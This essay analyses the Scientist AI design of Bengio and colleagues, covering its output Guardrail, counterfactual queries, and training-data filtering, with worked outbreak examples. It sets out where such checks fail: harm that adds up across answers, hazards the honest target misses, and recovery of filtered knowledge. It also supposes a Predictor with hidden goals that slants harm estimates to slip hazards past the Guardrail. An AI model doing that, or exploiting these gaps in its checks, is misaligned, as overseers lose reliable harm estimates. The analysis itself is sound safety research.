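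A single underestimate at that point may be enough. With the 1 per cent error rate from the chatbot example, one Predictor in a hundred would let the mechanism through. If there were 100 such findings, each sufficient for a disaster, and the errors were independent, about 63 per cent of Predictors would let at least one through. These numbers are as artificial as those in the chatbot example, but they show that failure in that example is extremely rare almost entirely because it requires thousands of errors to occur together.

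S1 does allow a harm that requires only one error, if that error is very large. If the honest target predicts grave danger from releasing the mechanism, a Predictor has to be badly wrong to miss it, and most well-trained Predictors may not make such an error. But the loss is an average over a huge number of questions, so a bad error on one of a million equally weighted questions adds only a millionth of its size to the loss. Bengio and colleagues require training to give questions about harm a minimum share of the weight, but the minimum applies to those questions as a group, so an individual hazard may still get very little.

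Their argument for accuracy has a similar limit. Under its assumptions, the share of people's questions that get unjustifiably confident answers shrinks toward zero as training continues, but Bengio and colleagues note that some such answers may remain on rare questions. This exception is serious for hazardous science, because the question that leads to a new and dangerous mechanism may be one that almost nobody asks.

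### When the honest target is itself dangerous

Suppose training succeeds so well that the Predictor matches the honest target exactly. The system's safety then depends on what Bengio and colleagues call guardrail-adequacy:

a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe.

The guardrail-adequacy condition is that if the system used the honest target both to answer questions and to run the Guardrail, the extra risk over the whole deployment would stay within the system threshold. Bengio and colleagues stress that the Guardrail's rule for single answers does not guarantee this, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. The safety argument requires checking or assuming the condition for each harmful event and each way of deploying the system. An appendix calls accuracy and guardrail-adequacy together the "irreducible burden" of the argument.

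The condition is fairly easy to accept for harms that depend on deceiving the Guardrail, since the honest target does not deceive. But accepting it for harms from disclosure means assuming most of what a safety argument would need to prove.

The condition could fail in the outbreak case even if every estimate is honest. Suppose the system answers twenty questions about the mechanism for different researchers, and each answer raises the log-odds of a deliberate release by 0.05. With a per-answer threshold α of 0.1, the Guardrail allows all twenty. If the increases add up, the total is 1.0, twice an A_safe of 0.5. The honest target then meets the paper's definition of a dangerous Predictor, although it has no hidden goal and has made no mistake.

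Bengio and colleagues do not work out what happens to their theorem in this case, but it follows from their definitions. The honest target has zero loss, and Predictors with almost zero loss give almost the same answers. These Predictors release the same answers and do about as much harm, unless some estimates of harm are so close to the Guardrail's threshold that a tiny error could change the decision. Nearly every Predictor whose loss is close enough to zero is therefore dangerous too.

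If random initialisation can produce Predictors in that band at all, R_shell is close to one. C_bad is at least one, because training has not changed anything at the first step. The theorem still holds, but it gives no useful limit on the probability of a dangerous Predictor, because the upper bound is about 100 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues show that, as computing power grows, the extra risk from the deployed system approaches that of the honest target. This is reassuring if the honest target stays within A_safe. If it does not, more training steadily moves the system towards a level of risk that its designers have ruled out, and a cruder Predictor that never found the mechanism might have been safer.

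The condition can also hold despite an undetected danger, because it uses the honest target's own estimates. Suppose the data suggest that the mechanism would be useless to an attacker, so the honest target estimates the total increase in log-odds at 0.01 when it is really 0.7. Guardrail-adequacy is then satisfied, the theorem may give a very low probability of danger, and the system still releases the mechanism. Bengio and colleagues call it a "separate, credible question" whether the data are good enough for the honest target to identify the relevant hazards. This may be especially hard for new discoveries, which have no record of harmful use.

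### What Bengio and colleagues claim

In their safety argument, Bengio and colleagues set aside deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, questions designed to trick the system, AI agents built on top of the Predictor, and deployments in which several Predictors interact.

The outbreak case involves neither misuse nor a mistake, so the argument bears on it only through the guardrail-adequacy condition and the question of whether the honest target identifies the hazard.

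LawZero's statement that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety goes further than the theorem. It is a fair summary for deception, because a Predictor can deceive the Guardrail only by giving inaccurate estimates of harm, but it is not true of disclosure, because a more accurate system may also find more truths that are dangerous to disclose.

The theorem is still relevant to disclosure, because a Predictor with hidden goals could deliberately cause the Guardrail to let hazards through, and no choice of threshold would fix that. If the theorem's assumptions hold, designers have some reason to believe that the Guardrail's estimates are at least not systematically slanted. *AI Safety* similarly describes the Scientist AI as a more trustworthy source of risk predictions that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

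### Asking as if nobody would read the answer

The 2025 design has another protection against manipulation, the counterfactual query. The user asks how likely an event would be if the system's answer had no influence on the world, for instance because someone deleted it immediately.

These queries are meant to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the system answers 10 per cent, people put in less money and effort, and the forecast proves right. An answer of 90 per cent would also prove right, because people would put in more. A system that preferred one of these futures could therefore bring it about without making an inaccurate forecast. The counterfactual question removes this choice because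 it concerns a case in which nobody reads the forecast, so the forecast cannot affect the outcome.

In the outbreak example, the counterfactual question would give the same probability, 0.69, because the mechanism was either at work or not before anyone asked. The assumption that nobody will read the answer affects only how the system works it out. The epidemiologist still reads the answer afterwards, and other people may too.

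If the Guardrail also assumed that nobody would read the system's answer, it would miss the harm from disclosure. Suppose the chance of a deliberate release is one in a thousand if the mechanism stays secret and two in a thousand if the system reveals it. Under that assumption, the Guardrail's estimate would be one in a thousand, which leaves out the risk added by revealing the mechanism. The 2025 paper avoids this by using a second copy of the system to estimate what would happen once people saw the first copy's answer.

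Counterfactual queries have other problems. If the imagined situation contradicts the training data, the probability the query asks for may be undefined, and any answer can then pass as correct. Heitzig also objects that once someone reads the answer, the assumption behind it is false, so the forecast does not describe the actual world. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues proposed asking instead how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer, and repeating the question for different answers. They said getting accurate replies was still an open problem.

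The July 2026 design searches for a self-consistent answer, a probability that the Predictor would still give after accounting for the effects of releasing it. If several answers qualify, as in the start-up example, ordinary code chooses one by rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig would remove even that choice by having the system report a set of probabilities that a mathematical rule determines in advance. The aim is to remove the system's discretion without reducing its influence, since people consult a forecaster to be informed.

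Disclosure harm comes from that influence. The statement that the mechanism is 69 per cent likely stays accurate after everyone has read it, so it passes the self-consistency test, but passing does not make it less dangerous.

### Whether giving an answer counts as acting

Some critics doubt that predicting and acting are sharply distinct. The 2025 paper contrasts a chess program with a classifier, but these critics pointed out that someone could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. If a person then plays whichever move it rates highest, the same system is playing chess, and the only change is that people call its outputs moves instead of ratings.

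This complaint predates the Scientist AI. In the online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one commenter argues that a flawed advanced AI goes wrong in much the same way whether people call it a tool or an agent. The commenter adds that designing a safe tool is not much easier than designing a safe agent, but does not deny that tools may be somewhat safer.

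Defenders reply that the difference lies in what determines the outputs. Suppose a player announces that he will now play the lowest-rated move. A program that selects its outputs in order to win would reverse its ratings, but a classifier trained only to rate moves correctly would not change them, and the player would lose. On this view, agency is a matter of degree and depends largely on training. A system that learns from a company's share price over many years is very likely to become an agent, while one that learns to match each answer to a fixed set of data is much less likely to. Consequence-invariant training is close to the second case.

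Critics accept that such measures reduce agency, but they doubt that the measures would work in systems far more capable than people. They also point out that users often act on answers in predictable ways. If engineers load whatever code the system suggests straight into a robot, the system's answers may push the world in a consistent direction even though it was trained only to give true answers.

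The defenders' reply convincingly explains why a predictor need not have hidden goals, but it does not prevent the disclosure of dangerous information. Releasing the Predictor's answer is an action with effects, whatever the Predictor is called. Because the Predictor does not take into account how people will respond, it gives the same answer to a doctor and an attacker.

A related objection is that an answer may be a dangerous plan. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the most promising approach might include building a powerful AI agent, and the system could recommend this without having any goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues partly accepted this in 2025, writing that generating plans that are likely to succeed might resemble maximizing a reward, and that a plan for a difficult goal might exploit loopholes in the safety instructions.

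In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio described using the same possibility deliberately, by asking an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal and using the answers to choose what to do. He said that a modified form of training could give such an agent the same kind of guarantees. The July 2026 theorem does not cover such agents.

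The Guardrail can check a plan as it would any other answer. For a public version of the system, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest two further restrictions. Users could ask only about facts and could not ask how agents would behave, for example what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. These rules would stop many direct requests for plans but would allow the outbreak question, which is about a fact and mentions no agent.

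## Removing hazardous hypotheses from the model or only from its answers

If the outbreak question can't be blocked, designers could try to keep the mechanism out of the model by giving the hazardous hypothesis a prior of zero or by removing the material that supports it from the training data. Either change could also limit what a thief would gain by copying the model. Alternatively, designers could let the posterior follow the evidence and withhold the hypothesis only from the model's answers.

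### Setting the prior to zero

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the data. Suppose the pathogen mechanism is real, and the designers set its prior to zero and scale up the other two so that they add up to one. The table gives the posteriors after the original outbreak records, and again after a second, independent set with the same likelihoods.

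| Hypothesis | One set, full system | One set, edited system | Two sets, full system | Two sets, edited system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals test only their sickest patients | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Patients in the region are older | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| The pathogen there works by a different mechanism | 0.69 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |

The edit moves the mechanism's 69 per cent probability to two false explanations, and more data do not correct the mistake. After the second set of records, the edited system assigns a 76 per cent probability to the false explanation that the patients are older. Further records of the same kind would push that figure towards 100 per cent.

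The error also affects answers to other questions. The agency wanted to know whether severe cases would remain unusually common once hospitals tested everyone. If the mechanism is real, the chance of this is 90 per cent. Using the first set of records, the full system forecasts 74 per cent and the edited system 38 per cent. The edited system can never forecast more than 60 per cent, because that is the highest probability under either remaining explanation. Officials who trusted it might close intensive-care beds that the region would soon need.

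The edited system also misestimates harm. Suppose someone asks a separate question whose answer would help an attacker only if the mechanism is real. If it is real, answering would raise the chance of a deliberate release from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. The full system assigns the mechanism a probability of 69 per cent, so it estimates that answering would raise the chance of release to about 1.7 in a thousand, an increase of about 0.5 in log-odds. With a per-answer threshold of 0.1, its Guardrail withholds the answer. The edited system estimates no increase, so its Guardrail lets the answer through.

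A milder penalty would hide the mechanism only temporarily. If the designers made the mechanism's prior a thousand times smaller relative to the others, its posterior would be 0.2 per cent after one set of records but 66 per cent after four. The system would give misleading answers until then and reveal the mechanism afterwards.

Designers would also have to know which hypotheses to remove, and they cannot list a mechanism that nobody has discovered. Even a known mechanism can be hard to remove, because many programs can express the same causal model. Bengio and colleagues note that it can be difficult to tell when two programs are equivalent. If the designers deleted one version, its weight could pass to another that they had missed.

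The July 2026 design does not allow such editing. Bengio and colleagues ask for a neutral prior and require it to be above zero for every causal model in the system's range. But their formal test of consequence-invariance would not detect an edited prior, because its reshufflings preserve whichever prior the designers choose. People have to enforce the prior's neutrality separately.

In their 2025 discussion of agency, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a classifier has a preference if it artificially gives one class twice the weight of another. Lowering a hypothesis's probability because people might misuse it would build in this kind of preference. The preference might be a good one, but a reader who saw a probability of 3 per cent could not tell whether the evidence was weak or the designers had lowered the number because they were worried about misuse.

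Editing the prior protects every answer at once, so no output check has to recognise the hazard. Anyone who stole the model would also get a version that gives the true hypothesis little or no probability. The loss of accuracy matters little if users never ask about anything that depends on that hypothesis. This might be true of a system with one routine task, but not of one that people use to look for unknown causes.

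### Removing hazardous material from the training data

Filtering the training data does not change the prior. A hypothesis that loses some of its supporting evidence becomes less probable but not impossible, and the posterior is still correct for the remaining data. Researchers have tested filtering on language models and protein models, but not on a theory sampler.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used a keyword list to flag documents that might concern dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4 per cent in the final phase. In a less strict version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and cleared almost half of them.

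O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on biology questions that serve as fairly harmless stand-ins for knowledge about weapons. Many of the questions were easy to guess, since the longest of the four answers was correct 46 per cent of the time. They therefore dropped the guessable questions and added a version in which the model never sees the four options together. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

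Filtering was also hard to undo. When developers try to suppress knowledge after the main training, a few hundred steps of further training on relevant text can usually restore it, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They could still answer hazardous questions well when given a passage that contained the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, reduced this ability. No tested combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied documents.

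O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models falsehoods. Of these experiments, this is the closest to moving weight onto false rival hypotheses. They used another AI model to rewrite hazard-related biology documents with errors, subtle in one version and obvious in another, and added the rewritten documents to the final training phase. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the test.

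Developers of biological models already filter training data. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes from across the living world, exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. James Black and colleagues found in 2025 that further training on the excluded genomes could improve some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous capabilities. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so the result does not show how much of the lost ability came back.

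Maiwald and colleagues could make that comparison because they trained filtered and unfiltered protein models themselves, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One task was to rank mutations by their effect on a protein, which larger models usually do better. When a filter removed all viral proteins from the training data, the improvement from the smallest to the largest model was only 36 per cent of the usual amount on viral proteins, but 99 per cent on other proteins. The filter therefore reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models. Yet further training on the removed proteins restored almost all the lost performance, for less than $80 in computing time even for the largest models.

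The computing cost of further training doesn't include the cost of finding suitable data. For protein models, the data add little because most of the relevant sequences are public. For the language models in *Deep Ignorance*, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for one long run of further training costs about $50. But O'Brien and colleagues note that the datasets and tests they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore protects most when the removed material is scarce.

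More precise filters remove more of the unwanted knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text, as a harmless test case, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to keep the rest of biology. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When they removed individual tokens instead, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Its scores on two sets of medical exam questions fell to around chance, and it lost a little knowledge of neighbouring biology.

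The two 2026 filtering studies found opposite effects of model size on recovery. The further training needed to recover, as a share of the original training, rose with size in the protein models but fell with size in Rathi and Radford's language models. This matters because the leading AI systems are far larger than any model in these experiments.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training steps that deliberately made a model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much further training on medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. The result is promising for models that developers plan to publish, but a Scientist AI could not use the method and stay honest, because the added training steps would move it away from the exact posterior on purpose.

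### Whether a filter can stop an inference

The Scientist AI's task is to infer causes that no document states, so filtering out documents that state a hazardous hypothesis need not remove it from the model. In the outbreak example, designers could delete every paper that describes the mechanism, and its probability would stay at 69 per cent, because that figure came from the prior and the patients' records. To lower it, they would have to delete the records themselves. If they removed half, and each half carried equal evidence, the probability would fall to 38 per cent, and the mechanism would still be the most probable explanation. If they removed all of them, the probability would return to its prior of 14 per cent, and the agency would learn nothing about its outbreak.

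Language models can already make some inferences of this kind. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether they could piece together a fact from hints scattered across their training documents. In one task, a model worked out that an unnamed city was Paris and used this to answer further questions. Such inferences were unreliable, especially in smaller models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested inference to an explanation, which is closer to what the Explainer does. GPT-4o had been trained on facts about invented chatbots and inferred which of them had produced sample replies, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no such ability. These models are now well behind the best and were not built to search for hidden causes, so the results probably understate what a working Scientist AI could infer.

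Filtering the protein models' training data reduced what they could work out from permitted data but did not prevent it. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the loss in performance stayed mostly within those families, so the models did not readily make up for it using related viruses. But when they trained the largest filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed, it closed 63 per cent of its original gap on viral proteins. An unfiltered model with the same extra training still did clearly better.

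Filtering the dataset by danger also conflicts with the Scientist AI's safety argument, in which Bengio and colleagues assume that the dataset, like the prior, serves only to inform the system about the world. They treat the selection of each record as part of the evidence, so a system with information about its designers' filter might infer something from the missing records.

The Guardrail also needs to understand hazards to estimate them. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still recognise medical text almost as well as unfiltered ones. The models trained on data with individual tokens removed also learned to refuse medical questions, at twice the rate of the unfiltered model. But the filtered models had trouble telling neurology texts from infectious disease texts. A Guardrail with similar gaps could refuse a whole subject, but would struggle to separate the dangerous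 answers from the useful ones.

### Narrow models and removable modules

Many users need only one part of science. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested making AI agents less dangerous by restricting their intelligence to a narrow field, either by training them on limited data or by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. They warned that this would not remove the risk entirely. The same restriction could limit the disclosure of hazardous hypotheses. A hospital's model for reading scans does not need virology, so if it were built without that knowledge, someone who misused or stole it would learn little about viruses.

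There is some evidence that such models can stay narrow. O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Lee and colleagues distilled models on filtered data and robustly suppressed an unwanted capability. The test was small, with models of at most 500 million parameters and 500 steps of further training.

Distillation requires care because a large model's answers can convey hazardous information without stating it. Suppose the agency distils a small forecasting model from the full system's answers, leaving out every sentence about the mechanism. The small model still learns the forecast that severe cases have a 74 per cent chance of remaining common. No mixture of the two harmless explanations gives more than 60 per cent, so the forecast shows that some other explanation is likely. That forecast alone does not reveal the mechanism, but thousands of related ones might narrow it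 down.

Training a separate model for each group of users is also expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method that adds small modules to a single model. During training, each module specialises in one sensitive field, and the developer can later switch it off to remove most of the model's ability in that field. They tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The modular model nearly matched five separately filtered models at a fifth of their training cost.

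Roland and colleagues tested whether further training would restore the removed abilities, but they used only about half a million tokens. They expect that someone with much more data or computing power could recover part of what was lost, as with filtered models. Someone who stole the model with every module in place would have all of its abilities without further training.

A developer could use either separate models or modules to give virologists access to virology knowledge while withholding it from the general public. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar approach in which a filtered model would receive hazardous reference documents only while serving trusted users. The ability to use supplied documents is a weakness in a model that anyone can download, but it would be useful for this kind of controlled access.

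None of these arrangements solves the outbreak case, because the epidemiologist needs the same science that contains the hazard, and a model too narrow to find the mechanism could not explain the outbreak.

### Keeping the hypothesis and controlling its release

The July 2026 design controls only what the system releases and leaves the posterior unchanged, so the system can still use the mechanism to forecast severe cases, and officials can keep the beds open. The Guardrail can also account for the mechanism when it estimates the harm of an answer. If it withholds the answer, the agency at least knows from "noprediction" that it has not received one. An edited prior would instead produce a confident false explanation, and the agency would have no reason to doubt it.

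The separation also puts the value judgement in the Guardrail's rule, where people can inspect it. If they decide the rule is too strict, or a new vaccine makes the mechanism less dangerous, they can change the rule without retraining the model. If designers had filtered the data instead, they would have to retrain the model or supply the missing material.

If hazardous hypotheses are removed only from the answers, the model still contains them. Maiwald and colleagues note that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can remove safety checks that run outside it. Theft would therefore raise the chance of release to one for every hypothesis at once, and the thief could choose which questions to ask. The Scientist AI might be especially useful to a thief because it expresses its theories in language that people can read. Its designers would have to protect the sampled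 hypotheses and the records of its reasoning as well as the weights. They would also have to guard against their own staff, some of whom would need access to all of these.

Keeping a model's weights secret also has drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues value open models because outsiders can study them and because they spread control over AI more widely. A developer that relies on a release check has to give up these benefits, because anyone with the published weights could run the model without the check. Bengio and colleagues accepted in 2025 that technical measures would not be enough to prevent misuse, and called for security around the system, legislation and international treaties.

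Controlling release is the better choice for a system that is meant to make discoveries and can stay on secure servers, because removing the hazard would damage both its forecasts and its ability to judge harm. For a model that developers intend to publish, filtering offers more protection, although a little further training can sometimes undo it. Developers could also combine the two approaches by giving most users narrow models and having a closely guarded full system check those models' answers. This would fit the 2025 requirement that a guardrail be at least as capable as the system it checks. The full system would only need to send out its decisions, so few people would need direct access to it.

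## How the output guardrail decides whether to release an answer

The guardrail has to decide whether to release an answer based on an uncertain forecast of harm. Bengio and his colleagues proposed three rules between 2024 and 2026, which differ mainly in how they handle disagreement among theories. The 2024 rule relies on the most alarming theory that is still plausible. The 2025 rule checks whether an output would break any plausible reading of a safety instruction. The 2026 rule averages over the theories and compares the danger of answering with the danger of withholding the answer.

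### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail that rejects any action or output whose probability of harm is too high. The true probability is unknown because nobody knows which theory of the world is true, so the paper looks for an upper limit on it that a machine could calculate from the data.

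If one of the theories is right but nobody knows which, averaging their forecasts of harm works well as long as most of them agree with the right one. If most of them disagree with it, the average can be far too low. The highest forecast is never lower than the right theory's, so a guardrail that acts on the highest forecast is safe whichever theory is right. But some theories fit the data so badly that their forecasts should not be enough to block an answer, so the rule needs a plausibility test to exclude them.

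The test ranks the theories from most to least probable given the data. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction κ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. (The 2024 paper calls this fraction α, a letter that the 2026 paper uses for a different threshold.) The central result is

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept.

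This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every proposed action and at every time, provided κ is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior.

The proof works because data produced by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the posterior never falls that low, it stays above κ. The combined posterior of any group of theories is at most one, so the true theory then always passes the plausibility test. The highest forecast among the theories kept is therefore at least as high as the true theory's forecast.

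In the outbreak example, the dangerous mechanism has a probability of 14 per cent before the patients' records arrive. Suppose the agency wants to publish a laboratory report on the pathogen. Publishing has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a deliberate release if the mechanism is real, and a 0.1 per cent chance if it is not. The average forecast is 0.8 per cent, so a guardrail that averages the theories and rejects anything above 1 per cent would allow publication. With κ at 0.1, the cautious guardrail keeps the mechanism and rejects the report because of the 5 per cent forecast. With κ at 0.2, it drops the mechanism, uses the 0.1 per cent forecast and allows publication.

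To keep its guarantee, the guardrail must consider more theories when the true theory has a low prior. If that prior is one in a million, a guarantee that holds with 95 per cent probability needs a κ below one in 20 million. If the leading theory has a posterior of one half, the guardrail may then have to consider up to about 14 million theories. For almost any new finding, at least one of them may well predict disaster. Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution first among the problems they leave open.

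The result also assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that the list is countable, and that the posteriors are exact. A simpler version of the rule picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm forecast, and uses that theory's forecast as the limit. It works only when the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source, and only after enough data has been collected. The theorem gives no figure for how much is enough. Independence is unrealistic for a system whose answers change what people do next.

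When the guardrail learns about harm from data, one theory may predict when harm occurs and another when someone records it. The two make the same predictions unless a record is wrong, so the guardrail cannot tell from the data which is right. If κ is low enough, the guardrail continues to consider both. This matters a great deal for disclosure, because someone who causes harm using a published mechanism has a strong reason to hide where the idea came from.

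### Testing the rule on an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the 2024 rule in a simulated game with ten slot-machine arms. A hidden pattern determines the average payout of each arm. There are 1,024 possible patterns, and the guardrail treats each as a theory. If a single payout exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The agent favours arms with high expected payouts, so its goal conflicts with safety. A game lasts at most 25 rounds, and the results are averages over 10,000 games.

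With κ close to zero, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With κ close to one, it rejected few arms and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories' forecasts, though at some settings it had more explosions and less reward than that guardrail. The averaging guardrail prevented every explosion when its rejection threshold was strict, but allowed many when the threshold was loose. Even a guardrail with access to the true pattern allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10 per cent risk in each round, because taking that risk 25 times gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

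Each pattern started with a probability of about one in 1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee when κ is above about 0.001. The guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but this was mostly due to fairly safe arms. When κ was high and an arm had a 50 per cent chance of exploding, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk.

*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes these tests as toy settings that allow exact Bayesian calculations. A real guardrail would have to approximate the posterior over a far larger set of theories, then search that set for the plausible theory under which harm is most likely. This search is much harder than estimating an average, which may explain why the later designs rely more on averages.

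### A second system that judges the answer

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed using a second instance of the Scientist AI as the guardrail for the first. It would judge whether a question or an answer poses an unacceptable risk, and the system would withhold the answer if the estimated probability of harm exceeded a threshold. They wanted it to prevent misuses such as the design of bioweapons. In the outbreak case the question is innocent, so the guardrail must judge the answer as well.

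The guardrail works in three steps:

1. **Interpretation check.** Its theory generator produces the plausible readings of a safety instruction, which people can write in ordinary language.
2. **Risk assessment.** Its inference machine estimates the probability that the output violates at least one of those readings.
3. **Decision.** If that probability is above the threshold, the guardrail rejects the output.

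Suppose the instruction is "do not help anyone cause an epidemic". A narrow reading forbids only practical directions, while a broad reading also forbids explanations that would make an epidemic easier to cause. The guardrail assigns a 70 per cent probability to the narrow reading being the intended one and 30 per cent to the broad reading. It estimates that an account of the pathogen's mechanism has a 1 per cent chance of violating the narrow reading and a 40 per cent chance of violating the broad one.

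The chance of violating at least one reading is 40 per cent, because anything that violates the narrow reading violates the broad one too. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the guardrail rejects the account. If it averaged over the readings instead, it would get about 13 per cent and release the account. Bengio and colleagues describe both approaches in the same paper.

When the guardrail rejects an answer, it could pass a doubtful case to a person, or a simpler system with narrower abilities could answer the user instead.

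The guardrail also rejects questions whose premises are impossible, because its estimate of harm would be undefined. Bengio and colleagues extend this rule to very improbable premises, especially where harm could result, because a capable system with conflicting instructions might use a far-fetched premise to get around a safety rule.

This could hinder scientific work, where useful questions often start from unlikely premises. The epidemiologist might ask how the disease would spread if it had come from an animal not known to carry it. That premise might have a one-in-a-million probability on present evidence and still be right. Passing such questions to a person would lose fewer useful ones than rejecting them automatically.

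The guardrail becomes stricter when its estimate of harm is uncertain. Suppose it estimates a 0.5 per cent chance of harm, but further computation might move that figure anywhere between 0.1 and 3 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, a cautious guardrail would withhold the answer. It could also use more computing time to write out explanations and arguments that narrow the range.

Bengio and colleagues want the same guardrail to screen proposed experiments. The system would choose experiments by how well they distinguish between theories, without regard to danger, and the most informative test of the outbreak mechanism might involve a more dangerous strain. A proposal can also cause harm before anyone carries it out, because a description of how to test a mechanism reveals the mechanism. The guardrail therefore has to estimate the danger of sharing the proposal as well as the danger of running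 the experiment.

They also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks, so that the system cannot easily get around it. Disclosure is another reason for this requirement, because to foresee what someone could do with a new mechanism, the guardrail has to understand it about as well as the system that found it.

A second instance of the same system automatically meets the requirement, but it is likely to have the same blind spots. The independent verification that *AI Safety* calls for might catch errors that the two copies share. The requirement also compares the guardrail only with the system it checks, so the guardrail might not foresee the conclusions that a reader with access to a more capable AI system could draw from an answer.

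As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, technical measures such as this guardrail are not enough without laws and treaties.

### Comparing release with abstention

The July 2026 design replaces the overall probability of harm with the change that an answer would cause. Once people have specified the harmful event H, the Scaffold settles on a candidate answer q, which is a probability for some statement. The Predictor estimates the probability of H twice, once on the assumption that the system releases q and once on the assumption that it returns "noprediction". The Guardrail calculates

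increase = logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, noprediction).

Here Q is the trained Predictor, and c is the context, which normally includes the question's context and can include a record of earlier ones. The logit of a probability is its log-odds. If the increase is at least α, the Guardrail withholds the answer q. Otherwise the system releases it.

Both estimates treat the output as an intervention, which means they change this one output and hold everything else fixed, including the rule for every other question. Comparing past occasions when the system answered with those when it abstained could mislead. If the system abstained more often during security alerts, for example, abstention would be associated with danger, and answering would look safer than it is.

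The 2026 rule is based on how much an answer would increase the risk. If the chance of a deliberate release is 3 per cent whether or not the system answers, the increase is zero and the Guardrail lets the answer through. An absolute threshold below 3 per cent would block every answer, including those that had no effect on the risk.

The comparison makes sense only if abstaining is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis. The formula also leaves out the benefits of an answer, except where the answer makes H less likely.

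Unlike the system threshold A_safe, the per-answer threshold α applies to the trained Predictor's own estimates, because no others are available when someone asks a question. Bengio and colleagues therefore advise setting α low enough to allow for errors in those estimates.

### What log-odds measure

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. An event with a probability of 0.1 has odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when the probability is 0.5, negative when it is lower and positive when it is higher.

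| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 0.001 | 1 to 999 | −6.9 |
| 0.000001 | 1 to 999,999 | −13.8 |

Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. With α at 0.5, that factor is about 1.65, so the Guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the odds of H by about 65 per cent or more. For rare events, the odds almost equal the probability, so the rule in effect limits the factor by which an answer can multiply the event's probability.

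Two cases show the consequences of using log-odds.

| | Rare event | More common event |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of H if the system abstains | 0.000001 | 0.010 |
| Probability of H if it answers | 0.00001 | 0.012 |
| Increase in probability | 0.000009 | 0.002 |
| Increase in log-odds | 2.3 | 0.18 |
| Decision with α = 0.5 | Withhold | Release |

The answer that the Guardrail releases adds about 220 times as much to the probability of harm as the one it withholds. If H would kill a million people in either case, the withheld answer would add nine expected deaths and the released answer would add 2,000.

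The rule is still defensible because many catastrophes are very unlikely in any given period, and an answer that makes one ten times more likely has probably supplied something an attacker was missing. If the Guardrail instead withheld only answers that add at least 0.001 to the probability, it would release that answer, along with a hundred similar answers about other rare events.

But the rule allows more added harm as the world becomes more dangerous. When the background probability is one in a million, an answer can add at most about 0.00000065. When it is 1 per cent, an answer can add about 0.6 percentage points. The most an answer can add is about 12 percentage points, when the probability rises from 44 to 56 per cent. To prevent this, designers could also limit the increase in probability itself. A limit of 0.001, for example, would stop the second answer in the table, while the log-odds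 rule would still stop the first.

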